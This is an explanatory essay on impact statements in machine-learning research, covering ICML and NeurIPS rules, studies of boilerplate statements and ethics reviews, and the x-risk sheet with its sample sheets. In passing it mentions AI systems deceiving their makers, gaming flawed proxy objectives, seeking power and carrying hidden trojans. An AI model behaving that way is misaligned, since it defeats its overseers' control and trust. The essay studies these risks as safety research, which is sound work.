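ICML's 2023 guidelines were a checklist for authors. In 2024, three years after NeurIPS dropped its compulsory section, ICML began to require a statement of "potential broader impact" in a separate section at the end of the paper. The wording of the requirement was close to that of the 2020 NeurIPS one. ICML also set up an ethics review committee that year, which it said would bring it into line with NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations.

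| | Separate section | Counts towards page limit | Easiest permitted answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required | No | "Not applicable", for very theoretical or very general work |
| NeurIPS 2021, 2025 and 2026 | Optional, but the checklist is required | Yes | "No" or "not applicable" on the checklist |
| ICML 2024 and 2026 | Required | No | Two stock sentences |

ICML's call for papers provides stock text saying that the goal of the work is "to advance the field of machine learning" and that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". In 2026 ICML allows authors to use this text verbatim, but encourages them to consider whether anything does deserve discussion, because the statement "will be apparent" if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review. Hullman quotes the 2024 version, which has the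 same wording apart from a grammatical error. In 2025 ICML again described the statement as required and excluded it from the page count.

Because the wording is fixed, anyone can find the papers that use it by searching the proceedings. The search would miss papers that change a few words, and a high count would be hard to interpret because the conference had told authors they could use the wording.

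ICML offers the text to authors whose work has implications that are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning". This condition covers far more work than the 2020 NeurIPS opt-out did. A statistician with a new theorem can use the text, and so can a team that has made a general-purpose model stronger, since people have discussed the consequences of stronger models at length. The condition is therefore loosest for gains in general capabilities, which researchers concerned about existential risk most want authors to discuss.

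ICML also narrowed its ethics rules. The 2024 version of *Publication Ethics* required authors to explain their decisions and possible mitigations "whenever there are risks associated with" their methods, data or applications. The 2025 version covered only risks "directly associated" with the work, and authors no longer had to deal comprehensively with general-purpose methods that somebody might apply in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". ICML also softened its example about weapons and human rights. In 2024, papers of this kind were to include reasonable recommendations for reducing the risks, but from 2025 authors "may also suggest" some where appropriate. The 2026 version, titled *Research Ethics*, keeps the narrower wording.

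The stock text is not enough for papers that use data sets containing copyrighted material, because ICML expects their impact statements to address the dispute over fair use. In 2026, ICML does not require impact statements for position papers, which argue for a view about the field, because it expects the paper itself to explain the impact.

In 2026 ICML also began publishing the originally submitted version of each accepted paper, along with its reviews and discussion. This change may matter more to people who study the statements, because they can now see what authors changed after acceptance, which was rarely possible with the 2020 statements.

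### When authors could leave it out

The 2021 checklist did not require authors to discuss societal impact in the paper itself. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, used a program to search the NeurIPS 2021 papers and their supplements for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9 percent. In 2020, about 90 percent of published papers had contained something more than an opt-out.

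The search would have missed any discussion that used none of the phrases, so Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match. They found no discussion of societal impact in any of them. Because the sample is so small, the true rate among papers without a match could still be as high as about 22 percent, which would mean that nearly half of all papers had a discussion. Even that would be a steep fall from 2020. The fall suggests that many authors in 2020 wrote a statement only because they had to, but the loss of the free space probably contributed as well, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

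Influential papers may have continued to include impact statements more often than others. The bachelor's thesis *Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications* (Lupşa, 2025) examined 49 highly cited NeurIPS papers published since 2020 and found that most had a dedicated impact section. Only about 28 percent of the 49 dated from 2020, so at least 11 of the roughly 35 later papers must have included a section that nobody required. Most of the 49 discussed effects on people, but the impact sections often left out the data used to train or test the system.

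Liu and colleagues then took a random sample of 231 of the 768 statements and labelled what the authors wrote about harm and who should deal with it.

| What authors wrote | Statements (of 231) |
| --- | --- |
| Discussed positive impacts | 84 (36%) |
| Warned about use outside the intended settings, or other misuse | 41 (18%) |
| Warned about malicious users | 33 (14%) |
| Proposed a way to reduce the harm | 26 (11%) |
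| Wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 (8%) |
| Put a way to reduce the harm into practice | 5 (2%) |
| Claimed that the benefits outweigh the harms | 2 (1%) |

Few of these authors were obliged to write at length. NeurIPS had asked only about harm, but more than a third discussed benefits, some of them exclusively. Authors who described malicious users often named the same few dangers, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, and one team mentioned biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues point out that these harms differ enormously in severity.

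Other authors traced the harm to biased data, or to a flawed expert whose behaviour the system would imitate. In all these cases, the danger comes from someone or something other than the paper's method. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that authors feel little control over the consequences. But some authors may have been right. One team wrote that people could use its new way of representing video for purposes "beyond our control", which is true of any published technique.

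### Who was supposed to prevent the harm

When authors did say who was responsible for the harm, they often did not name themselves. Some left it to the practitioners who would apply the method, and told them to use "caution" or "care" without explaining what to be careful about. Some argued that their paper had the same problems as every other paper in its subfield and added no new ones. Others left it to future work. One team wrote that further study of how to measure uncertainty would be essential before anyone used its method in the real world.

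Proposals for reducing harm were often just as vague. One team admitted that people could use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. It proposed that "it should be ensured" that nobody used the method for a purpose with negative social impacts, but did not say who should ensure this or how.

Even the five statements that describe a remedy already in place are weaker evidence than they look. In the one that Liu and colleagues quote, the researchers note the environmental impact of training transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) and offer their own approximation algorithm, which needs much less computation, as mitigation. Researchers want such algorithms anyway, so this team would probably have developed theirs without any thought of the environment.

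Liu and colleagues warn that writing a statement could make things worse, because an author who explains at length why the consequences are out of her hands may come to believe it more firmly. They do not test this. The danger differs from the false sense of security that Prunkl and colleagues predicted, because it affects the author whether or not anyone reads the statement.

### What ethics reviewers added

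NeurIPS kept ethics review separate from the checklist, and in 2021 some of the reviews became public. Liu and colleagues studied 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers, which included all the accepted papers that had gone through ethics review and the rejected papers whose authors agreed to publish their reviews. The ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers stayed private, so the sample leaves out most of the papers that reviewers flagged.

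About 22 percent of the reviews raised matters of policy, such as missing documentation of ethical approval for research on people or animals, and about 70 percent raised questions that needed more judgement. The reviewers were often more concrete than the authors in Liu's sample. One pointed out that a voice conversion method could help white supremacists harass people. Another noted that a technique for identifying individuals from a few of their decisions would interest marketers and the police.

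Two thirds of the reviews suggested adding text, and 6 percent suggested removing some. About half recommended that authors identify or discuss a problem, while 27 percent recommended doing something to reduce it. One reviewer told a team that it did not have to fix the two concerns raised in the review, only explain how they affected the model's value. A few requests affected the research itself. A reviewer asked one team to drop an experiment that predicted how attractive people were. Another team promised to replace 80 Million Tiny Images, a data set its creators had withdrawn, and said it had used the data only because an earlier paper had.

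Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. But they could already see the scores from their ordinary reviewers, and they had an incentive to be agreeable while the decision was pending. The conference checked whether authors made the promised changes only when acceptance was conditional on them, which was rare.

Ethics reviewers also sometimes made the argument that Liu and colleagues criticise authors for making. In 14 of the reviews, they described the problem as belonging to the whole subfield, and some gave this as a reason not to reject the paper. One wrote that the use of two questionable but established data sets "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". It is fair not to penalise one team for a problem its whole subfield shares, but this also means that ethics review of individual papers may never fix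 such a problem.

### A test for boilerplate

One test for boilerplate is whether the text would fit an unrelated paper unchanged. The test is easy to apply because the reader does not have to guess how hard the author thought. The results differ quite a lot between statements from different years.

- The figures on gender and occupations in the 2020 paper on GPT-3 describe that model alone. Nobody could move them to a paper on another model, so this passage is clearly not boilerplate.
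- A 2021 team working on privacy in medical machine learning listed technical settings that reduced the risk of an attack, such as a deeper network, and added that it planned to use the method with hospitals. This passage belongs to its paper too.
- Another 2021 paper is about clustering, which means sorting data into groups, when some of the data are missing. Its authors wrote that clustering in general has "potential issues with fairness and privacy", and that they expected to add nothing new. This could go into any clustering paper. With one noun changed, it could go into almost any paper at all.
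- A third 2021 team wrote that "as a theoretical work" its paper should have no negative societal impacts. Every theory paper could use the sentence unchanged.

The ICML text of 2024 and 2026 fails by design, since the conference wrote it for papers it had never seen.

The test needs judgement in cases like the clustering statement, which passes if the test is taken literally because the word "clustering" would look odd in a paper on speech recognition. A stricter version would blank out the name of the technique and check how much information remains. The clustering statement would have almost none left. The medical statement would still pass.

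An ethics reviewer had asked the medical team to write more specifically about how known privacy criticisms applied to its work. The published passage is one of the best statements Liu and colleagues quote, and it may have taken this outside expert's request to produce it. Liu and colleagues did not compare the passage with the submitted draft.

The test measures how much information a statement gives about its own paper, which mainly interests people who hope to learn about risks from the published record. It does not measure whether the statement is honest, correct or complete. An author can pass by describing a trivial harm in great detail and leaving out the serious one, and a statement that fails can still be correct.

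A specific impact statement was always weak evidence of reflection, and language models make it weaker. Given a paper's abstract, a model can easily write a paragraph that names the method, a plausible misuse and a suitable remedy. That paragraph would be too specific to move to another paper, yet the authors may have given the matter no thought. ICML's 2026 rules allow authors to use language models for writing as long as they take full responsibility for the text, and NeurIPS does not ask authors to document help with editing.

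### Bad incentives or honest short answers?

Hullman found many of the statements she had studied "fairly vacuous". They used words like privacy and fairness but engaged little with research on either. She blames this on the conditions under which authors write. In her view, authors gain nothing by being frank about what could go wrong with their own work, cannot see how reviewers use the statement, and dislike the idea that a poor one could get the paper rejected.

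The rules support her explanation. NeurIPS tells authors that a "no" is not normally grounds for rejection, and ICML gives them the minimum acceptable answer. In 2026 NeurIPS still told reviewers on its evaluations and data sets track to reward authors for candor about harm, but an author who answers in one line runs little risk. The guidance also remains limited in places. ICML's 2026 call for papers refers authors to a post written for NeurIPS 2020 for advice on writing the statement.

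Compulsion does not explain all of the boilerplate. The authors in Liu's sample could have answered "no" and left the subject out, but they still wrote the same stock dangers and disclaimers. This suggests that authors may write boilerplate more because they don't know what else to write than because they face too little pressure. If so, stricter enforcement would mostly produce longer boilerplate.

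Others argue that a short answer is often correct, because someone with a very general result may have nothing specific to report. If a conference requires 200 words from that person, it will get speculation, and readers will find it harder to pick out the papers with real risks. When authors use ICML's stock text, readers can at least see that they chose not to discuss the paper's impact.

This is a good defence of short statements in pure theory, but people stretch it to cover work that is only a few steps from an application. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a team left out the negative consequences of what an ethics reviewer called a "very 'upstream' methodological contribution", meaning a general method far from any product. The reviewer still asked for a discussion of possible applications. The team denied ignoring the issue but promised to expand its discussion to cover social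 robotics and surveillance, which shows that it could name a sensitive use of its method once asked.

Liu and colleagues recommend that authors begin with the harms specific to their paper and then state which ones they share with the subfield. The clustering team could still give its short answer, but only after looking for harms specific to its paper. Liu and colleagues also suggest that authors consider harm by well-intentioned users. Restricting access to code may help against criminals, but it doesn't stop a doctor from trusting a model too much.

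Hullman proposes that authors cite existing criticism in the related-work section and add their own thoughts only where they see a gap. She expects this to be easier as well as better, because it would turn an exercise that feels "religious" to many authors into one that uses their "secular" skills. It would also show where no critical research exists yet.

Citations can become boilerplate too. The commenter who opposed Hullman's plan claimed that this had already happened in deep learning. He said that authors cite certain critical papers from around 2020 because readers expect them to, and ignore newer and better ones. He gave no figures, but a reference shared by every paper on a technique would do badly on the stricter test. Hullman was less pessimistic, and assumed that researchers doing low-risk work would still be free to leave the subject out.

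She did not claim to be certain that her version would work. In her replies to comments, she doubted that the current statements are useful, but thought they were probably here to stay and so worth improving. She proposed an experiment in which some authors write about impact as part of related work and others in a separate section, to see which group finds it easier and which writes better statements. The experiment would take little effort, and a conference with thousands of submissions a year would have no trouble finding participants.

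## What does an x-risk sheet ask of a safety paper?

Authors use an x-risk sheet to explain how their work reduces existential risk and why it does more for safety than for general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika published the questionnaire in an appendix to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for researchers who do experimental work in machine learning. Authors answer seven of its 15 items in writing. The other eight are checkboxes, and each tick counts against the paper. The appendix also includes a blank template and five sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in for existing papers.

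### Why papers left out existential risk

Many people went into AI safety because they worried about advanced AI, but their papers seldom explained how the research would make a catastrophe less likely. In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length.

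Hendrycks and three colleagues deliberately said little about existential risk in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, their 2021 agenda for an academic audience. In comments for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks explained that they had avoided phrases such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so as not to alienate readers, and had only hinted at existential risks or written "permanent catastrophe" instead. He would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection could help against engineered microorganisms and deceptive AI systems. He later did so in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts in which he and a co-author went through many of the same problems from the perspective of existential risk.

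The argument was therefore available, but only outside the paper. The x-risk sheet puts it in the paper, where other researchers can check it against the results.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger had already tried something similar for whole fields. They described 29 research directions and considered the possible harmful side effects of each, which they called a "highly rudimentary methodology" that was very far from maturity. Later that year, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored existing research areas on how much they help with existential safety, how much a researcher can learn from them, and how neglected they were or would be in 2015, 2020 and 2030. For helpfulness, he gave 1 out of 10 to out-of-distribution robustness (how well models cope with inputs unlike their training data)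 and 3 to agent foundations (the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason). He called the scores entirely subjective and hoped they would help students and researchers who were thinking of changing fields.

A grade for a whole field reveals little about any one paper in it. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite neither of these works, but they use their sheet to ask researchers a similar question about a single paper.

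### Items 1 to 4: how the work reduces risk

The first eight items concern the work's long-term impact on advanced AI systems. In item 1, authors outline how the work is intended to reduce existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that authors also answer likely objections or say what would change their minds. They want to know whether the work steers AI development in a safer direction, a lower bar than making advanced AI completely safe.

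Items 2 and 3 come from risk analysis, which engineers and disaster planners use to find dangers before an accident. In risk analysis, risk depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a source of danger, such as a river that floods. Exposure is the extent of contact with it, such as the number of houses on the flood plain. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard does damage, which for a house depends partly on the strength of its walls. People often write risk as the product of the three, because lowering any one lowers the risk. The ability to cope after a disaster also matters.

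Three of the sample sheets show what this means for AI:

- *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* introduced 25 text adventure games that measure whether AI agents behave morally. A model with better values is less of a hazard in itself.
- Anomaly detection reduces exposure. It doesn't remove the danger, but it can alert operators while they still have time to act.
- Adversarial training reduces vulnerability by making a model harder to fool.

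In item 2, authors name the hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes that the work affects directly. Suggestions in the instructions include weaponised AI, models that deceive their makers, and value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanently entrenched. In item 3, authors describe diffuse effects, which influence safety through contributing factors such as the cost of safety features, industry standards, audits, whistleblower protection and competition between companies.

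Item 3 exists because Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the demand for a single chain of causes leading from a paper to a prevented catastrophe. Older methods of accident analysis look for such chains. *Summary of ML Safety Course* describes one, failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the root causes of possible failures and rank them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. These methods assume that causes lead to effects in a straight line, which is not true of complex systems.

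AI development is a complex system in which companies, regulators and rival states react to one another. A paper that turns a vague safety problem into a standard test might make several kinds of disaster less likely, even if no one can identify the steps by which it would prevent any particular one. If authors had to trace those steps, they would have to leave out this benefit or invent an explanation.

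Item 3 is too easy to answer. Four of the five sample sheets list safety culture among the diffuse effects, and almost any safety paper could probably do the same. The instructions don't explain how to tell a large effect on safety culture from a negligible one.

For item 4, authors describe a future scenario in which their research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. If they can't, they describe one in which it would be highly beneficial. Authors who use the second scenario concede that their work may be useful but probably won't prevent a catastrophe.

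This test is imperfect. A disaster can cause many sudden deaths without being existential, and value lock-in, which the paper lists as a danger, could be existential without causing any sudden deaths.

### Items 5 to 8: whether the work will matter

Good ideas often have no effect on real systems. Items 5 to 8 are boxes for four reasons why this might happen.

Authors tick item 5, "result fragility", if their findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, have not been demonstrated on leading-edge tasks or models, or depend heavily on hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that plausible ideas are abundant in deep learning, so an untested one has relatively low expected value.

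This reflects their general preference for experiments. They doubt that thought alone can reveal a complex system's important features, and they expect theorists to take longer to notice that an idea won't work. They concede that abstract work can clarify goals and uncover possible failures, and that experiments on today's systems would lose some of their value if machine learning changed fundamentally. In one sample sheet, for the mathematical paper *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they leave item 5 empty because they consider the paper's assumptions weak. A stricter reader might tick the box, since a proof about simplified decision problems isn't a demonstration on a leading-edge model.

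Item 6, "problem difficulty", is the hardest to interpret. Authors tick it if it is implausible that any practical system could ever do much better than humans at the task. A tick counts against the project because, if people are already close to the best possible performance, an AI system that reaches human level will have the skill anyway, and today's specialised methods may become obsolete.

The sample sheet for *Neural Cleanse* gives an example of a problem that passes. That paper is about finding trojans, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off in a neural network. Unaided humans can't find trojans even in current networks, so a human-level AI would not automatically be able to either.

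Item 7 is a box to tick if an approach depends strongly on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability. Hendrycks and Mazeika base it partly on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which Richard Sutton argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Their other ground is Gilb's law, according to which any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable. People labelled the morality of every action in the Jiminy Cricket games by hand, but the sheet leaves the box empty on the grounds that the methods, once running, don't rely on people, which addresses Gilb's law better than Sutton's argument.

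Item 8, "competitive pressures", is for work that trades off strongly against intelligence, other general capabilities or economic usefulness. A company that adopts a safety method with this trade-off may lose customers to one that does not, so the method may never spread without firm regulation. The sheet for *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* has this item ticked and compares an AI system that doesn't seek power to an employee without ambition, who may be less desirable for certain jobs.

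### Items 9 to 15: safety against capabilities

The next six items cover the balance between safety and capabilities. In item 9, authors argue that their work improves safety more than general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika say the simplest way to do this is to argue that the work improves safety and does not appreciably advance capabilities as a side effect. They recommend elsewhere that researchers measure both effects, but the sheet has no separate place for the results.

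In item 10, authors argue against their own work by naming a way it could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer. The Jiminy Cricket sheet gives a useful answer, a side effect that few readers would have thought of without it. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers modified a popular software library so that it generated text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently, and others could use that improvement for ordinary capabilities research. The answer for *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is "N/A".

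Four boxes follow:

| Item | Authors tick the box if | Why a tick counts against the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11. General tasks | The work advances tasks that usually belong to capabilities research | It suggests clear capabilities externalities |
| 12. General goals | The work improves, or helps research on, any of a long list of general abilities | It also suggests clear capabilities externalities |
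| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | General cognitive ability or level of education strongly predicts the skill in people | Improving the skill may amount to making the model more intelligent |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | The safety gain comes with, or results from, progress in other capabilities | The capabilities externalities may be relatively high |

Item 12 is the broadest. It lists reasoning, planning, efficiency and scalability, but also helpfulness and "executing clear instructions", so a team that trained a language model to follow users' intentions would have to tick the box even if safety was its only motive.

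Item 13 uses a comparison with people to judge whether improving a particular trait in a model would also make it more capable in general. Intelligent people are not necessarily honest or kind, so teaching a model to be honest need not make it much more capable in general. Teaching it to solve unfamiliar abstract problems is different, because that skill is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika mean by general cognitive ability. The comparison is only some evidence, since skills that are correlated in people may not be correlated in a neural network.

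Item 15 is for clarifications and uncertainties. In the sample sheets, it mostly contains the reasons for ticking a box or leaving it empty, which readers need because the boxes have no room for an explanation.

### A sheet for adversarial training

One of the samples is for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by altering the pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. Madry and colleagues made classifiers more resistant with a form of adversarial training. For each training image, an attack program searches for the small alteration that causes the largest error, and the network then learns to classify the altered image correctly. In symbols, training looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average of

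max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all alterations δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where x is an image, y is its correct label and L measures the network's error. The limit ε sets how large an alteration can be, and the letter p stands for the way of measuring its size. One common choice is the largest change to any single pixel.

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the sheet using "we", as if the paper were their own, so the "intended" link to existential risk is their interpretation of someone else's research.

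One argument links adversarial robustness to existential risk through proxy misspecification. Developers cannot write down everything people value, so they give an AI system a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for it. In future, the proxy might be a neural network trained to score actions by how well they fit human values, while a second system searches for the highest-scoring actions. That second system may find actions that score well only because of errors in the network, much as an attacker who knows the inner workings of an image classifier can search for images that fool it. A scoring network that resists such attacks should be harder to exploit.

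The weak point, which Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge in the sheet, is that measures of distance between images may be irrelevant to proxies. The difference between two pictures is easy to calculate, but there is no obvious equivalent for two plans to run a company. They answer that adversarial training could still work if somebody found a suitable measure, and that advanced AI systems may include image recognition, which would benefit from the existing method. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that future attacks might be neither small nor foreseen.

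Other researchers shared the concern about proxies. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that most plans for aligning AI implicitly depend on helper systems to train or check the main one, and that machine learning systems are exploitable by default. But it describes progress on adversarial robustness as only modest despite a lot of attention, and presents alignment methods that still work when a helper fails as more promising. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and his co-author also admitted that no model had reached human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple dataset of handwritten digits. This evidence supports the sheet's account of the problem, but makes adversarial training look less likely to solve it.

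Item 2 of the sheet lists proxy gaming, proxy misspecification and AI systems that aggressively carry out the wrong routine. According to item 3, the research gave the field a metric to work on, with diffuse effects that include more reliable monitoring tools and a better safety culture. Item 4 describes an AI system with significant power over human lives that finds a way to score highly without doing what people want. The sheet doesn't specify what the system controls or how people would die, so the scenario would fit almost any paper on misspecified objectives.

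Only items 6 and 8 have ticks. For item 8, Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), makes training considerably more expensive and is harder to implement. For these reasons, most image classifiers in real use did without it in 2022. Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that cheaper versions will eventually make the safety benefits worth the drawbacks.

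They don't explain why they ticked item 6. They probably reasoned that tiny alterations don't fool people, so a system has little room to do better than people. If so, the tick is a serious concession, because a future human-level AI might be just as hard to fool without any adversarial training.

In item 9, the sheet concludes that the method directly improves the safety-capabilities balance, because it makes models safer and slightly worse at their ordinary task. Item 8 counts the same loss of accuracy against the paper. Both can be right, since a method that lowers accuracy may be unlikely to speed up AI and also unlikely to find users. But if companies don't use the method, it does little for the safety of their systems. The sheet's reply is that attacks are already a security problem, so companies cannot simply ignore them.

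The answer to item 10 mentions that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. Items 11 and 12 are still unticked because, according to item 15, this was a one-off gain with limited potential and was not part of Madry's paper.

This accounting is not quite fair, because the main benefit in item 1, protecting proxies for human values, is also outside Madry's paper and depends on what other people later do with the method. The instructions allow this because they let authors argue for their "work or line of work" when explaining how it reduces risk. Authors who claim the future benefits of a whole line of research should count its side effects too.

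### A sheet for Outlier Exposure

Another sample sheet is for *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich. An anomaly detector flags inputs that differ from what a system normally sees. The three researchers found that showing detectors a diverse set of real-world outliers during training made the detectors much better at spotting types of anomaly they had never encountered.

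| | Adversarial training | Outlier Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main factor it reduces | Vulnerability | Exposure |
| Future scenario | A powerful AI system exploits a flawed objective | Rogue actors get hold of weapons of mass destruction, and a detector flags their suspicious behaviour in time |
| Cost of using it | Lower accuracy and much more expensive training | Low |
| Possible harm | Related methods have improved language models | Totalitarian regimes could use detectors to strengthen their hold |
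| Boxes with a tick | 6 and 8 | 13 |

Outlier Exposure has no tick for competitive pressures because it is simple and needs few resources. Its tick is at item 13, for the link between spotting anomalies and general ability in people. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that human-level detection is often not good enough, for instance against large-scale intrusions into computer networks, and that machines could become much better at it than people.

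The sheet is also more open about possible harm. Besides the danger from totalitarian regimes, it mentions that anomaly detection could contribute to active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it would learn most from. If active learning became much more powerful, the research could indirectly speed up progress in general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika leave item 12 empty because there had been little crossover between the two fields.

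The paper deals less well with the danger of totalitarianism. It states that the "myriad benefits outweigh this risk" but doesn't compare the two. Some NeurIPS statements dismissed harms in the same way in 2020. The claim matters more here because the paper itself describes a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential risk.

### No score and no reviewer

According to the instructions at the top of the sheet, no single answer decisively shows whether a paper is relevant to reducing existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika present all five sample papers as reducing existential risk, even though each paper's sheet has at least one tick. Across the five sheets, six of the 40 boxes are ticked, only one of them in the part about capabilities.

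The sheet has no total score, so the two ticks for adversarial training don't make it a worse paper than one with a single tick. Hendrycks and Mazeika do roughly rate whole research problems, but not individual papers, with one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness and anomaly detection both have three dots for importance and two for tractability, but adversarial robustness has one for neglectedness and anomaly detection has two.

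Authors can describe a catastrophe in an x-risk sheet without estimating how likely it is or how much their work would change the odds. Without those estimates, a reader can't tell work that helps a little with a likely problem from work that helps a lot with an unlikely one. The estimates might not help much, because most would be guesses, but even a rough range would show what the authors believed.

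The sheet also sets no threshold for ticking a box. Its questions use words such as "strongly", "markedly" and "highly", which authors interpret for themselves. Jiminy Cricket acknowledges in its sheet that faster text generation contributes to general capabilities research, but leaves item 12 unticked because other tools already offered similar speed. That is a reasonable judgement, but another team could have ticked the box for the same code.

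Finally, nobody has the job of checking the answers. NeurIPS reviewers in 2020 had to say whether a broader impact statement was adequate, but authors who fill in an x-risk sheet assess their own work and have an interest in the result. Clerical mistakes could also go unnoticed. The template that Hendrycks and Mazeika provide has placeholder ticks in seven of its eight boxes, and authors who forget to clear them will seem to admit to seven weaknesses.

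## Who has used x-risk sheets, and do the sheets tell strong cases from weak ones?

Few researchers seem to have used the x-risk sheet. Apart from the five samples by Hendrycks and Mazeika, at least eight papers from June 2022 to March 2024 include a completed sheet, and Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote half of these. Some answers report a measurement or name a danger that comes from the paper itself, while others would suit almost any paper on the same subject.

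### Eight papers

In order of date, the eight are:

- *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which tests how well AI models answer questions about future events
- *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on training AI systems with feedback from people who are experts in different things
- *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper on aligning AI with human values at several levels of society
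- *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which looks for contradictions in a model's answers when nobody can tell whether the answers are right
- *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and steering what happens inside a language model
- *SuperHF* (2023), on a simpler way to train language models on human preferences
- *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test for automated attacks on language models and for the models' defences
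- *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, with a method for making models forget it

The count of eight is a minimum, because the searches for the sheet's standard wording were not exhaustive and would miss authors who reworded the items. Those searches found nothing later than March 2024. Even several times as many sheets would be far fewer than the statements NeurIPS published in 2020, but the sheet, unlike those statements, was voluntary.

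Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the papers on forecasting and representation engineering and both of the 2024 benchmarks. All four appear in *AI Safety Research*, the publication list of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks leads. The other four papers are not on the list, which suggests that the sheet reached people outside the center, although some of them may have had personal ties to it.

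The Center for AI Safety has a policy, close to item 14 of the sheet, of not pursuing research that makes models safer by making them more capable in general. Researchers who follow the policy have already ruled out the projects that would do worst on that item, so a sheet from this group that shows no problems is better evidence of how the group picks projects than of how well the questionnaire works.

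### $50,000 for an explanation

In 2022, researchers also had a financial reason to write about existential risk. Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini organised the *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* at that year's NeurIPS, a one-day event held online on 9 December. Workshops run alongside the main conference and choose their own papers. To the organisers' knowledge, theirs was the first at a leading machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. The description NeurIPS published uses the more cautious phrase "long-term and long-tail safety risks".

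The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for the best papers. The ML Safety Newsletter announced that the other $50,000 would go to papers that discussed how they related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. The deadline was 30 September. Authors had to explain the connection adequately and engage with existing arguments for existential risk or strategies for reducing it. The newsletter did not mention the x-risk sheet or say how many papers would share the money.

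The condition about existing arguments was useful because a general claim to improve safety culture would not have met it. But neither condition covered side effects on general capabilities, so authors could compete for the prize without answering the questions in the second half of the sheet.

When NeurIPS required a statement from everyone, authors with nothing to report still had to write something. Entering a prize competition is optional, so those who enter are more likely to have an argument, or at least to make an effort, and judges have to read what they write. But a prize attracts only the most confident cases. It provides no record of authors who looked for a link to existential risk and found none, whereas the 2020 requirement at least recorded the opt-outs.

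A prize for the explanation also rewards people for finding a link to x-risk. One poster at the workshop was on limiting the damage that AI agents do when their objectives are badly specified, which many safety researchers would consider relevant without an explanation. Another was on classifying images when some categories have far fewer examples than others, and competing for the prize with that work would have taken more ingenuity. Because the organisers kept the explanation separate from the research, a good explanation could in principle win without especially good research.

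It is uncertain whether the prize encouraged anyone to fill in a sheet. *The Expertise Problem* dates from November 2022, between the deadline and the workshop, and the multi-level framework dates from January 2023. The timing is consistent with both papers having competed for the prize, but it doesn't show that either did.

### What authors wrote about capabilities

Items 9 and 10 are the most useful for comparing sheets, because authors have to argue first for their work and then against it.

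| | *SuperHF* | *HarmBench* | *The WMDP Benchmark* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item 9: why it helps safety more than capabilities | Safety results improved, with no significant change in capabilities | All the tasks are harmful ones, so the benchmark should encourage tools that improve robustness | Unlearning removes certain capabilities and adds none |
| Item 10: how it could do harm | It is much easier to implement than the usual method | More reliable AI would be more profitable to deploy with less supervision | The questions could serve as a roadmap for malicious use |

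*SuperHF* has the strongest answer to item 9, because its authors measured both effects and others can repeat the tests. They wanted to simplify the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Item 10 notes that the difficulty of RLHF may have kept it largely within big laboratories. An easier method could therefore spread this kind of training to many more developers, even if it made no single model more capable. Item 10 is useful here because no benchmark score would reveal that side effect.

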